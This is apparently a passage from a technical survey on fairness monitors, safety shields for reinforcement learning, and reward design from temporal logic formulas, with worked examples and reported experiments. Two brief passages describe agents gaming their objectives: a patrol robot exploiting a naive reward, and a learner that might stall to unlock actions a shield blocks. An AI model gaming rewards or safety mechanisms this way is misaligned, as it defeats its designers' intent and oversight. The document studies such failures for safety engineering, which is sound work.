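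Monitoring can take a lot of memory even for formulas with only "for all". If all traces must agree on q, the monitor can store the first trace and compare each new one with it. If traces must agree on q only when they agree on p, the monitor has to remember the q values for every pattern of p it has seen. Equal treatment is a requirement of the second kind, where p is the application and q is the decision.

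*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a system's decisions as one long trace instead of separate traces. Two similar cases that received different treatment then lie in the same trace, and the requirement becomes an ordinary safety property, because no later decision can repair the violation. The paper's tool, Clemont, raises an alarm when two inputs lie within a chosen distance of each other but their outputs differ by more than a chosen amount, and it lists the earlier cases that conflict with the new one. Clemont took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision for models with more than 350 million parameters and inputs with about 150,000 dimensions. It found many violations even in models trained to treat similar inputs alike. An empty list of conflicts does not prove that the model is fair, because a conflicting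 pair may not have arrived yet.

### Statistical monitors of fairness

*Group fairness* compares rates between groups instead of individual cases. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires that a bank approve loans for groups A and B at nearly equal rates. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that estimate the difference between the groups' rates after every decision and give an interval around the estimate with a confidence level.

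They measure fairness on the run that takes place, not as an average over possible runs. To show why, they imagine two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses only that coin forever. Averaged over both possibilities, heads and tails are equally likely, but every actual run is heavily biased. Similarly, a bank that chose at random which group to favour, and then kept to its choice, would be fair on average but unfair in every actual run.

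In the simplest case, where the observations are independent and their probabilities fixed, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

ε = √((b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of observations, a and b are the lowest and highest values that one observation can take, and δ is the permitted probability of error. For an error rate, b − a = 1. With δ = 0.05, a thousand conversations give an interval of ±4.3 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 8% does not refute "below 5%". After 20,000 conversations the interval is about ±1 point, and the same observed rate does.

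This guarantee is *pointwise*, meaning that at each moment the interval contains the true value with 95% probability. An operator who checks after every decision and raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes a fair value has many chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also offer *uniform* monitors, whose intervals have a 95% probability of all being correct simultaneously. These intervals are somewhat wider, in the best case by a factor that grows only like √(log log n).

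A monitor needs far more observations when it cannot see everything that influences a decision. In a simulated lending process with 171 hidden states, the monitor needed an upper limit on how long the starting state noticeably affects the process, and the available limit was very cautious, at about 170,000 steps. Reducing the error on demographic parity to 0.1 would have taken about 10¹² observations. With independent decisions and fixed approval rates, the formula above gives that precision after about 740 applicants per group. After some 700 million steps of the simulation, the estimate had nearly converged, but the interval still covered every possible value. An update took 47 microseconds on average, so computing time was not the obstacle.

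These monitors only raise warnings, whereas fairness shields can also change decisions. The results assume that the process stays the same, which is no longer true once the bank retrains its model.

Other researchers have focused on making the rules easier to write. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses them in RTLola, a language in which a monitor computes new streams of values from incoming data. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that adds operators for conditional probabilities, so that demographic parity takes one line. They tested it on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The rule that COMPAS should identify future reoffenders at similar rates in each group shrank from 30 lines to 13. The alarm compares observed frequencies with a threshold,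 so a small sample can set it off by chance, although users can pull early estimates towards an expected value.

Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions of December 2025, which EU law requires Google to report. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. They suggest that the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. The monitor does not measure whether a decision was right, so these differences do not show which users get worse decisions.

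## Shields for reinforcement learning

Unlike a fairness monitor, a shield can replace a decision before it takes effect. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment. Researchers have developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent or learner acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It starts with no information about which actions lead to high reward, so it has to try them. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the function that chooses its actions, to collect as much reward as possible.

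A learner that has never driven into a wall has no data on what happens when it does, so it will eventually try. The usual remedy is to penalise harmful actions with a large negative reward, but the learner receives the penalty only after the harm has occurred. Many algorithms also continue to take occasional random actions to find better ones. The 2025 review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that a learner may choose an unsafe action even after it has stopped exploring and takes only the actions it rates highest.

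### From traffic lights to learners

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, considered the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have to coordinate with other lights, car sensors and pedestrian buttons, which can make it too complex to verify. Only a few rules are critical, however:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
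- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both have red.

Bloem and colleagues' shield sits between the controller and the traffic lights and corrects any output that would break a rule. Keeping both roads permanently red would satisfy all three rules, so they also required *minimum interference*, which means the shield may change the output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and then as little as possible. They could not use Schneider's method of halting the program or Ligatti's method of holding actions back, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment.

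*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) replaces the controller with a learner. A learner's actions change its environment, and an action that looks harmless now may make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Computing the shield therefore requires a model of how the environment can respond.

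### Computing a shield

The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game, which the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. It has six steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton that enters an error state as soon as it has read a bad prefix.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment. For each situation and each action, the model lists every result that could follow, without probabilities.
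3. Combine the two, so that each combined state records both the state of the automaton and the situation in the model.
4. Delete every combined state in which the automaton is in its error state.
5. Delete every state in which each available action has at least one possible result among the deleted states. Repeat until a round deletes nothing.
6. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions whose possible results all remain.

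The remaining states form the *winning region*. From any of them, the agent has an action that keeps it in the region however the environment responds. Computing this region takes time linear in the size of the combined model.

For example, a water tank has levels 0 to 7, where 0 (empty, e) and 7 (full, f) are forbidden, so the formula is G(¬e ∧ ¬f). A controller decides whether to open the inflow valve or keep it closed. Each opening lasts two steps and adds 1 or 2 units in each step. When the valve is closed, the tank loses 0 or 1 unit per step. Apart from the error state, a combined state consists of the level and whether the second step of an opening is still to come.

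Step 4 deletes levels 0 and 7. The first round of step 5 deletes two more states, levels 5 and 6 with a second open step still to come. The controller must keep the valve open in these states, and one more open step can raise the water from 5 to 7 and will raise it from 6 to at least 7. The next round deletes nothing, because the controller can open the valve at level 1 and keep it closed from level 2 upwards.

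| Level | Highest level an opening can lead to | Lowest level after one closed step | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Open |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | Open or keep closed |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Keep closed |
| 4, 5, 6 | Above 7 | 3, 4, 5 | Keep closed |

At level 3, opening the valve raises the water to level 4 or 5 at the next step, and both are allowed. The shield still blocks this action because a second step with the valve open could raise the water from 5 to 7. An enforcer that checked only the next level would allow the valve to open. Halting the controller one step later would not prevent the rise, because the valve would stay open.

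Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method using the example of a 100-litre tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, so their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The combined model has 602 states.

### What the shield guarantees

If the model includes every response the real environment can make, and the starting state lies in the winning region, no run of the shielded learner contains a bad prefix. This holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield bars an action only when it must, because some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far could cause a violation after that action, whatever the learner did next. The shield therefore bars opening the valve at level 3 even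 if the real inflow almost never adds 2 units twice in a row.

The guarantee can fail if the model leaves out something the environment can do. Suppose the real tank has a leak and can lose 2 units in one step. At level 2 the shield permits the controller to keep the valve closed, and the tank can run dry. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction also counts the game as won once the environment does something the model excludes, and the shield permits every action from then on. Engineers who want protection after that have to add a fallback, such as braking or landing.

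The shield also relies on the labelling function, which determines which propositions are true. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system recognises the obstacle. If the tank's gauge gave the same reading for levels 1 and 3, no action would be safe at that reading, because level 1 requires opening the valve and level 3 forbids it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, study learners that observe only part of the state. A cautious shield for such a learner permits only actions that are safe in every state the learner could be in.

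### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. In *pre-shielding*, it gives the learner a list of the safe actions, and the learner picks one. In *post-shielding*, the learner picks any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a restricted list of actions, which versions of some common algorithms can do. Post-shielding works with any learner, including one that has finished training and was not designed for a shield.

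Post-shielding can interfere with learning, though. Suppose the learner chooses to open the valve at level 3 and the shield keeps it closed. The reward that follows results from the closed valve, so the designer has to decide what the learner should record for "open". Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The learner can record a penalty, which teaches it to avoid the action without experiencing the harm, or it can record the reward it received. With the second option, it may never learn to avoid choosing "open" at level 3, because the shield prevents the bad consequences. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

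The learner can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The learner can then update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

### Effects on learning

As long as a shield does not change, the shield and the environment together behave like an ordinary environment with fewer actions. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary environments will therefore find the best policy the shield permits, provided it can also observe the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues tested how fast this happens.

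| Environment | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Only unshielded learners had negative rewards |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Only a shielded learner with a three-action ranking found the best path |
| Car circling a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | The unshielded learner still crashed at the end of training, the shielded one never did |
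| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | – | About the same score, without violations |
| Hot-water tank | Never dry or overflowing, each valve setting kept for three seconds | Under 1 s | Both learners found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

In the 9 × 9 grid they also gave an unshielded learner large penalties for unsafe actions, and it never reached the highest reward, possibly because the penalties made it too cautious to take the best route. The *Seaquest* result is less realistic than it looks, because the learner's only input was the screen, while the shield got depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would need sensors for all of these.

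A shield can also slow learning, since a learner may need experience near the danger to understand its task. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flew between buildings while wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. Shields that allowed a collision risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward.

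### Shields that allow some risk

Against an opponent that may do anything possible, many realistic tasks have no safe action at all. A sensor may fail at any moment, and another vehicle may behave wildly. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the opponent with probabilities. For each action, a model checker computes the risk, which is the lowest probability of a violation the agent can still achieve if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if

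δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 they all do. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits risks of up to 2%. Because it compares actions with one another instead of using a fixed limit, at least one action always remains.

The method was tested on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. The ghosts' behavior was modeled from observations in small mazes, and the shield had a lookahead of ten steps. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

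| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield for the largest maze took almost six hours to compute on one processor core. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift completed 16% of its training runs without a shield and 71% when a shield was active at the eight crossings nearest the exit.

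These shields do not limit the total risk of a run. Suppose a shield allows at most a 10% chance of a crash within four steps, and taking a shortcut causes a crash 10% of the time. The shield permits the shortcut at every step, because taking it once and then acting safely stays within the limit. An agent that takes the shortcut at all four steps has about a 34% chance of crashing.

### Why learn if there is already a model?

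Learning can still be useful when a model good enough for a shield is available, because a shield needs a model only of the danger. In a small example such as the eight-level tank, the same model is enough to compute the best behaviour without learning, if the rewards are known too. In Pac-Man, whether a ghost can catch the player depends on where the player and the ghosts are. The best route also depends on which dots are left, and each additional dot doubles the number of cases. For the standard maze, Jansen and colleagues put the model of the danger at roughly 10¹² states and the full model at 10⁵⁰. They could check the smaller model in pieces, but nobody could compute an optimal policy directly from the larger one.

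The model of the danger can also be much less detailed. The tank model allows for "1 or 2 units" without giving the probability of each, and it leaves out the heater, whose energy use the controller in the original example has to learn. The car's shield only needed data on which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

The objection is stronger where the danger depends on as many details as the task itself. It is hard to imagine, for example, a small model of the ways a conversation can harm someone. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but consider it unavoidable because there is no way to know which actions are unsafe without a model.

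The model a shield needs is easier to obtain for a computer game than for a physical environment. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield needs no separate model because it runs the game's emulator a few steps ahead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid world's code with a single command, so the user never has to write or read it. Both methods work because the environment is itself a program, unlike a street or a hospital.

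### Shields from data

If nobody can write down the model, it can be estimated from data, but a small sample can make a dangerous action look safe. An action that crashes 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing no crash in 20 trials. Its estimated risk would then be zero, and a shield based on that estimate would always permit it.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) therefore uses a range for each unknown probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. The shield uses the worst value in every range. It also keeps a *violation budget*, which records how much risk the agent may still take. With a budget of 10%, an action known to crash 10% of the time uses up the whole budget, so if the agent survives, the shield permits no further risk. This prevents the agent from taking the shortcut repeatedly. If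 the data only narrow the crash rate to between 5% and 15%, the shield uses 15% and blocks the action from the start.

Within the estimated ranges, the shield provably permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. As data accumulate, the ranges shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive. In experiments, learners with this shield received more reward as the number of samples grew, while an existing kind of shield based on single estimates sometimes exceeded the permitted risk. However, the data have to come from a simulator or from earlier runs in which somebody had to try the dangerous actions without this protection.

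In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and Galesloot (2026) collect the data during training. They assume the designer knows which results each action can have but not how likely each result is. The shield may start very cautious, and it loosens as the estimates of these probabilities improve. One open question is how often to recompute the shield. Each change also alters the environment the learner faces, so the usual convergence argument, which assumes a fixed shield, no longer applies directly.

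Other recent methods replace the model with a learned estimate of danger:

- *ProSh* (2025) trains a backup critic, a function that estimates how risky an action is. The guarantee depends on how accurate this critic is, which is a particular problem early in training. The theory covers only environments without chance events.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how a physical system moves, together with a measure of its own uncertainty, and switches to a prepared backup policy when necessary. Its proof of safety with high probability requires the learned model to be properly calibrated.
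- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that judged single steps, and the learner performed its task equally well.

A learned estimate lets engineers use shields where they have no model, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate. The estimate is likely to be least accurate for rare events because there is little data on them.

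### Fairness shields

The same kind of backward computation can keep a series of decisions fair. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a shield behind a classifier that recommends accepting or rejecting applicants one at a time. The shield receives each applicant's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. After a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon, the difference between the groups must not exceed a set threshold.

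The algorithm works backwards from the horizon, where it gives every fair outcome a cost of 0 and every unfair one an infinite cost, which has the same effect as deleting that state. At each earlier point, it chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. For demographic parity, the result depends only on how many members of each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to distinguish every possible history, and it runs in polynomial time.

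This shield depends much less on a model than the others. It uses an estimate of who will apply in future, but a wrong estimate only makes its interventions less efficient. The guarantee holds for every order of applicants because the shield controls the final decisions and can count them exactly. In the worst case, it could satisfy demographic parity by rejecting everyone.

Cano and colleagues tested classifiers on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the threshold for demographic parity in 44% of cases after 100 decisions. For *equal opportunity*, which compares approval rates only among applicants who deserve approval, they exceeded the threshold in 65% of cases after 75 decisions. Classifiers with a shield never exceeded either threshold. For a threshold of 10 percentage points, the loss of accuracy stayed below 9% for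 demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the loss varied widely and reached 52 to 54% on German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, which would make the classifier nearly useless.

Decisions that are fair within each period can be unfair over several periods combined. Suppose that a bank rejects all its applicants in one quarter, 1 from group A and 49 from group B, and accepts all its applicants in the next, 49 from group A and 1 from group B. The two groups have equal approval rates in each quarter, 0% in the first and 100% in the second, but over both quarters the bank has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B. In tests over ten periods of 50 decisions, a shield that started afresh in each period achieved demographic parity in about 96% of cases, while one that was recomputed each period from the full history achieved it in all of them.

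### Blocked progress and liveness

Computing a shield can delete every state, leaving no safe way to act. If the forbidden upper level of the small tank is 5 instead of 7, the deletion continues past the first round. Level 3 with a second open step to come is now unsafe, which makes opening the valve at level 1 unsafe too. Keeping it closed at level 1 may empty the tank, so level 1 is deleted. Level 2 is deleted next because a closed step may lead to level 1, and levels 3 and 4 follow for the same reason. No state remains, so the designer has to relax the rule or use a larger tank.

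More often, safe actions exist but do not bring the agent closer to its goal. A drone can avoid collisions by staying on the ground, but if the only route to its target involves some risk, a strict shield permanently blocks that route. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it once progress resumes. This gives up some safety while the agent is stuck, and a capable learner might discover that stalling gives it access to blocked actions.

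The drone's eventual arrival is a liveness property. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can help by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, for example by not letting the battery run down on the way. Arrival then depends on the learner. It is enough to assume, for example, that the learner keeps trying every permitted action at random from time to time, so that it eventually finds the way.

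"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose the learner picks one of four directions at random in 5% of its steps and otherwise follows a policy that avoids the target. If reaching the target takes five correct moves in a row, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 3 billion. The assumption no longer holds once training ends and the random choices stop.

Without it, the shield has to force the agent to move towards the target at some point, and no moment is clearly the right one, as with blocking the stolen card. One approach assigns a penalty to each intervention and each violation, and minimises the total. Another sets a deadline, such as 30 minutes. The deletion then also removes every state from which the wind could make the drone late, and the shield steers the drone towards the target as soon as further waiting could make it miss the deadline. If the model allows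 the wind to blow the drone back every time, the deletion removes the starting state too, and no shield for this rule exists.

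## Temporal formulas as goals for learning systems

A shield blocks unsafe actions, but the learner still needs a reward to learn its task. Engineers usually write this reward by hand, and small mistakes in it can produce unintended behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the reward from a temporal formula.

Suppose a robot should patrol between rooms A and B forever and never enter room C. If the propositions A, B and C are true when the robot is in the room of that name, the task is

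G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬C

A reward that depends only on the robot's position and current move cannot distinguish between a robot that has come back from B and one that never went there. If the reward is 1 for every step in A or B and −100 for entering C, the robot earns the most by going to A and staying there. Rewarding only arrivals doesn't help, since the robot can keep stepping in and out of A.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also gives short formulas for three standard exercises, G up (balance a pole on a cart), F goal (drive a car up a hill) and F G up (swing a pendulum up and hold it there). *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adds that people can check a trained policy against the formula independently of the training. The learning algorithm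 can also use the formula's structure from the start, but it can discover an ordinary reward only by trying actions.

### From the formula to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton.
2. Add the automaton's current state to what the learner observes.
3. Give a reward whenever the automaton enters an accepting state.
4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

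The automaton for the patrol task needs four states. It starts in "needs A", moves to "needs B" when the robot reaches A, and moves to the accepting state "round complete" when the robot reaches B. From there it continues as it would from "needs A". If the robot enters C, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

| Step | Robot's position | Automaton state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
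| 0 | Corridor | Needs A | 0 |
| 1 | A | Needs B | 0 |
| 2 | A | Needs B | 0 |
| 3 | Corridor | Needs B | 0 |
| 4 | B | Round complete | 1 |
| 5 | Corridor | Needs A | 0 |

Waiting in A at step 2 gives the robot no reward. The robot is in the same corridor at steps 3 and 5, but the automaton state differs, so the policy can send the robot towards B at step 3 and towards A at step 5. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) note in *DeepLTL* that the combined system of positions and automaton states doesn't have to be built in advance. A program can update the automaton state after each step, using the output of the labelling function.

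Some formulas need an automaton that guesses. For example, F G A means "from some step on, the robot is always in A", and the automaton has to guess when that final stay begins. A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton allows such guesses only as jumps from its first part to its second, which is deterministic and contains all the accepting states. The learner can treat each jump as an extra action. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) gives the example F red ∨ F G green, where one jump commits the learner to reaching a red area and the other to staying in a green area from then on.

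According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues first proposed LTL as a goal for model-free learners in 2014. They used Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance condition. Hahn and colleagues later found cases in which the resulting rewards favoured the wrong policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) used limit-deterministic automata instead, as did Hasanbeig and colleagues.

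An engineer can also write the automaton directly and attach any numbers to its transitions. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call such an automaton a *reward machine*. Because the learner has access to the machine, it can learn more from each step. When the robot walks from the corridor into A, for example, the learner can compute what that move would have earned in every other state of the machine and update all those estimates together.

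### Discounting can favour the wrong policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total reward finite, but it can favour a policy that violates the formula.

Suppose the robot can take two routes. A round on the short route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk of entering C, while a round on the long route takes 50 steps and carries no risk. On the short route the robot eventually enters C with probability 1, so only the long route satisfies the formula. With one point per round, a route is worth x/(1 − x), where x is 0.99 · γ¹⁰ for the short route and γ⁵⁰ for the long one. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth about 8.6 and the long one about 1.5. The long route is worth more only when γ exceeds about 0.99975, and this threshold depends on the 1% risk, which the learner does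 not know.

As Alur and colleagues explain, Hahn and colleagues avoid discounting time. Each time the automaton accepts, the run ends in a winning state with probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises its chance of ever winning. The long route wins with probability 1 for any λ below 1, while the short route wins about half the time at λ = 0.99. But λ can be too low. Suppose a faulty door permanently traps the robot in 10% of its attempts to start on the long route, which lowers that route's chance of winning to 90%. At λ = 0.5 the short route wins 98% of the time, so the learner prefers it. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses one discount factor at accepting states and another elsewhere. This method has the same limitation, because the factors have to be close enough to 1 and how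 close depends on the unknown probabilities.

Alur and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for discounted reward machines if the environment stays unchanged. Even for F b, no such machine makes the right policy optimal for every possible set of probabilities. Average reward per step works for F b and G ¬b, but it fails for G F b if the machine reads only the propositions, because b may be true infinitely often and still so rarely that the average stays low. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) constructs average rewards for all LTL formulas by letting the machine also depend on the environment's states and actions. Any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but finding such a policy may still take arbitrarily many trials.

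### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's probabilities, because the learner is not given them.

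Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that such an algorithm exists for a formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. Their argument uses two environments. In both, the learner starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to state h with probability p, the other to state q with probability p, and otherwise the learner stays in g. It can never leave h or q. The environments differ only in which action leads to h.

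Let the goal be F h and let p be one in a million. A learner that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1 in the long run. After 10 million steps, its chance of still being in g is about 0.005%. But in 10,000 trials, the chance of leaving g even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of cases, every trial ends in g and the two environments produce identical data. The learner can only guess. For any policy, the chances of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that is nearly perfect in one is nearly useless in the other. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

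N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

on the number of trials. For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶ this is about 1.6 million, and for p = 10⁻⁹ it is 1.6 billion. Whatever number the designer fixes in advance, some environment requires more.

The safety property G ¬q is just as hard. The action that leads to h never leads to q, while the other action eventually leads to q with probability 1, but 10,000 trials usually reveal neither fact. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties in general. A learner has to predict violations it may have no data on, while a monitor only has to recognise them.

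The remaining formulas are those on which a monitor reaches a verdict on every trace, such as "the agent answers within the first three steps". "The agent answers every request within three steps" does not qualify, because another request can always follow. Yang and colleagues show that each formula outside this group has a trace that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop after any number of rounds could change whether the formula holds. They place that loop at g.

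These theorems concern the worst case, and a learner may do well in an environment without rare events. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, the algorithms learned but needed more samples as p fell. The worst case still matters for safety because a policy with a one-in-a-million risk of violating a rule at each step will probably pass 10,000 trial steps without a violation, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a million steps of use. A shield avoids the problem because its model already lists which results are possible.

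### What the alternatives change

One response is to make distant events count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1. With discount factor λ, F q has the value λⁿ if q first becomes true at step n, and G q has the value 1 − λⁿ if q first becomes false at step n. Another response is to evaluate formulas over only a fixed number of steps. The table shows the effect of both on the two environments with p = 10⁻⁶.

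| Meaning of the formula | F h, right action | F h, wrong action | G ¬q, right action | G ¬q, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| First 1,000 steps only | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

Both changes make learning possible by making the choice of action almost irrelevant. If the designer accepts an error of 0.01, either action will do. Yang and colleagues proved a general condition in 2023: a goal is PAC-learnable if any two traces that agree for long enough receive nearly the same score. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, as do Bozkurt and colleagues' rewards at any fixed setting. The geometric LTL in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) also meets it. In this logic, each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step.

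Discounting may be an improvement for liveness properties, since people usually want the good thing to happen soon, but it barely penalizes late violations of safety properties. With λ = 0.999, a robot that enters C at step 10,000 scores 0.99995 on G ¬C, almost as much as one that never enters C.

Discounting also hides conflicts between rules. G q ∧ F ¬q is a contradiction in LTL, but Alur and colleagues show that its discounted version has a positive value, because a conjunction takes the lower of its two parts' values and both can be positive. With λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps q true for 69 steps and then makes it false, which gives a value of about 0.5. A company with two incompatible rules would get a compromise between them with no warning that they conflict.

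A designer who wants to keep the formula's meaning can supply information about the environment instead. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs the *recurrence time*, roughly the number of steps after which a run has very probably shown its long-term behaviour. Designers who don't know the recurrence time can calculate an upper bound on it from the smallest nonzero probability of any transition.

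They tested the algorithm on a small grid where an agent had to visit two squares infinitely often and avoid a trap. With the automaton included, there were 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time was 19 steps. For this problem, the theorem requires about 71 million samples for each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes, and every run they observed ended with an optimal policy, which suggests that far fewer samples would be enough. The upper limit on the recurrence time is much cruder than the sample requirement. Calculated from the smallest probability in the grid, 0.2, it is about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, compared with the actual 19. In a street or a hospital, the probability of the rarest event is also hard to know, and if the designer's estimate is too high, the guarantee no longer holds.

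A last option is to weaken the guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues that runs for a set time and outputs how far its policy might be from the best. This gap can be 1, which means the policy may be as bad as possible.

### Degrees of satisfaction

A learner that is rewarded only at accepting states has nothing to learn from if it never reaches one by chance. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) can provide feedback on near misses. Its basic statements compare measurements with thresholds, and its operators have time limits. A formula's *robustness* on a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as approximately how far the measurements could change before the verdict changes.

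Suppose a robot must stay more than 0.5 metres from any wall for three seconds and come within 1 metre of its charger in that time. Measured once a second, its distance d from the nearest wall is 2.0, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.5 metres, and its distance c from the charger is 4.0, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.3 metres.

| Formula | Robustness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G (d > 0.5), for 3 seconds | Lowest value of d − 0.5 | 0.2 |
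| F (c < 1), within 3 seconds | Highest value of 1 − c | −0.3 |
| Both | Lower of the two | −0.3 |

The robot missed the charger by 0.3 metres. A run that ended 2 metres from it would score −1, so the learner's score improves as the robot gets closer, even before it first succeeds. The final score isn't known during a run, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that is certain to contain it. After one second, the robustness of the wall requirement can be no higher than 0.6, the lowest margin so far, and no lower than −0.5, because a distance cannot be negative.

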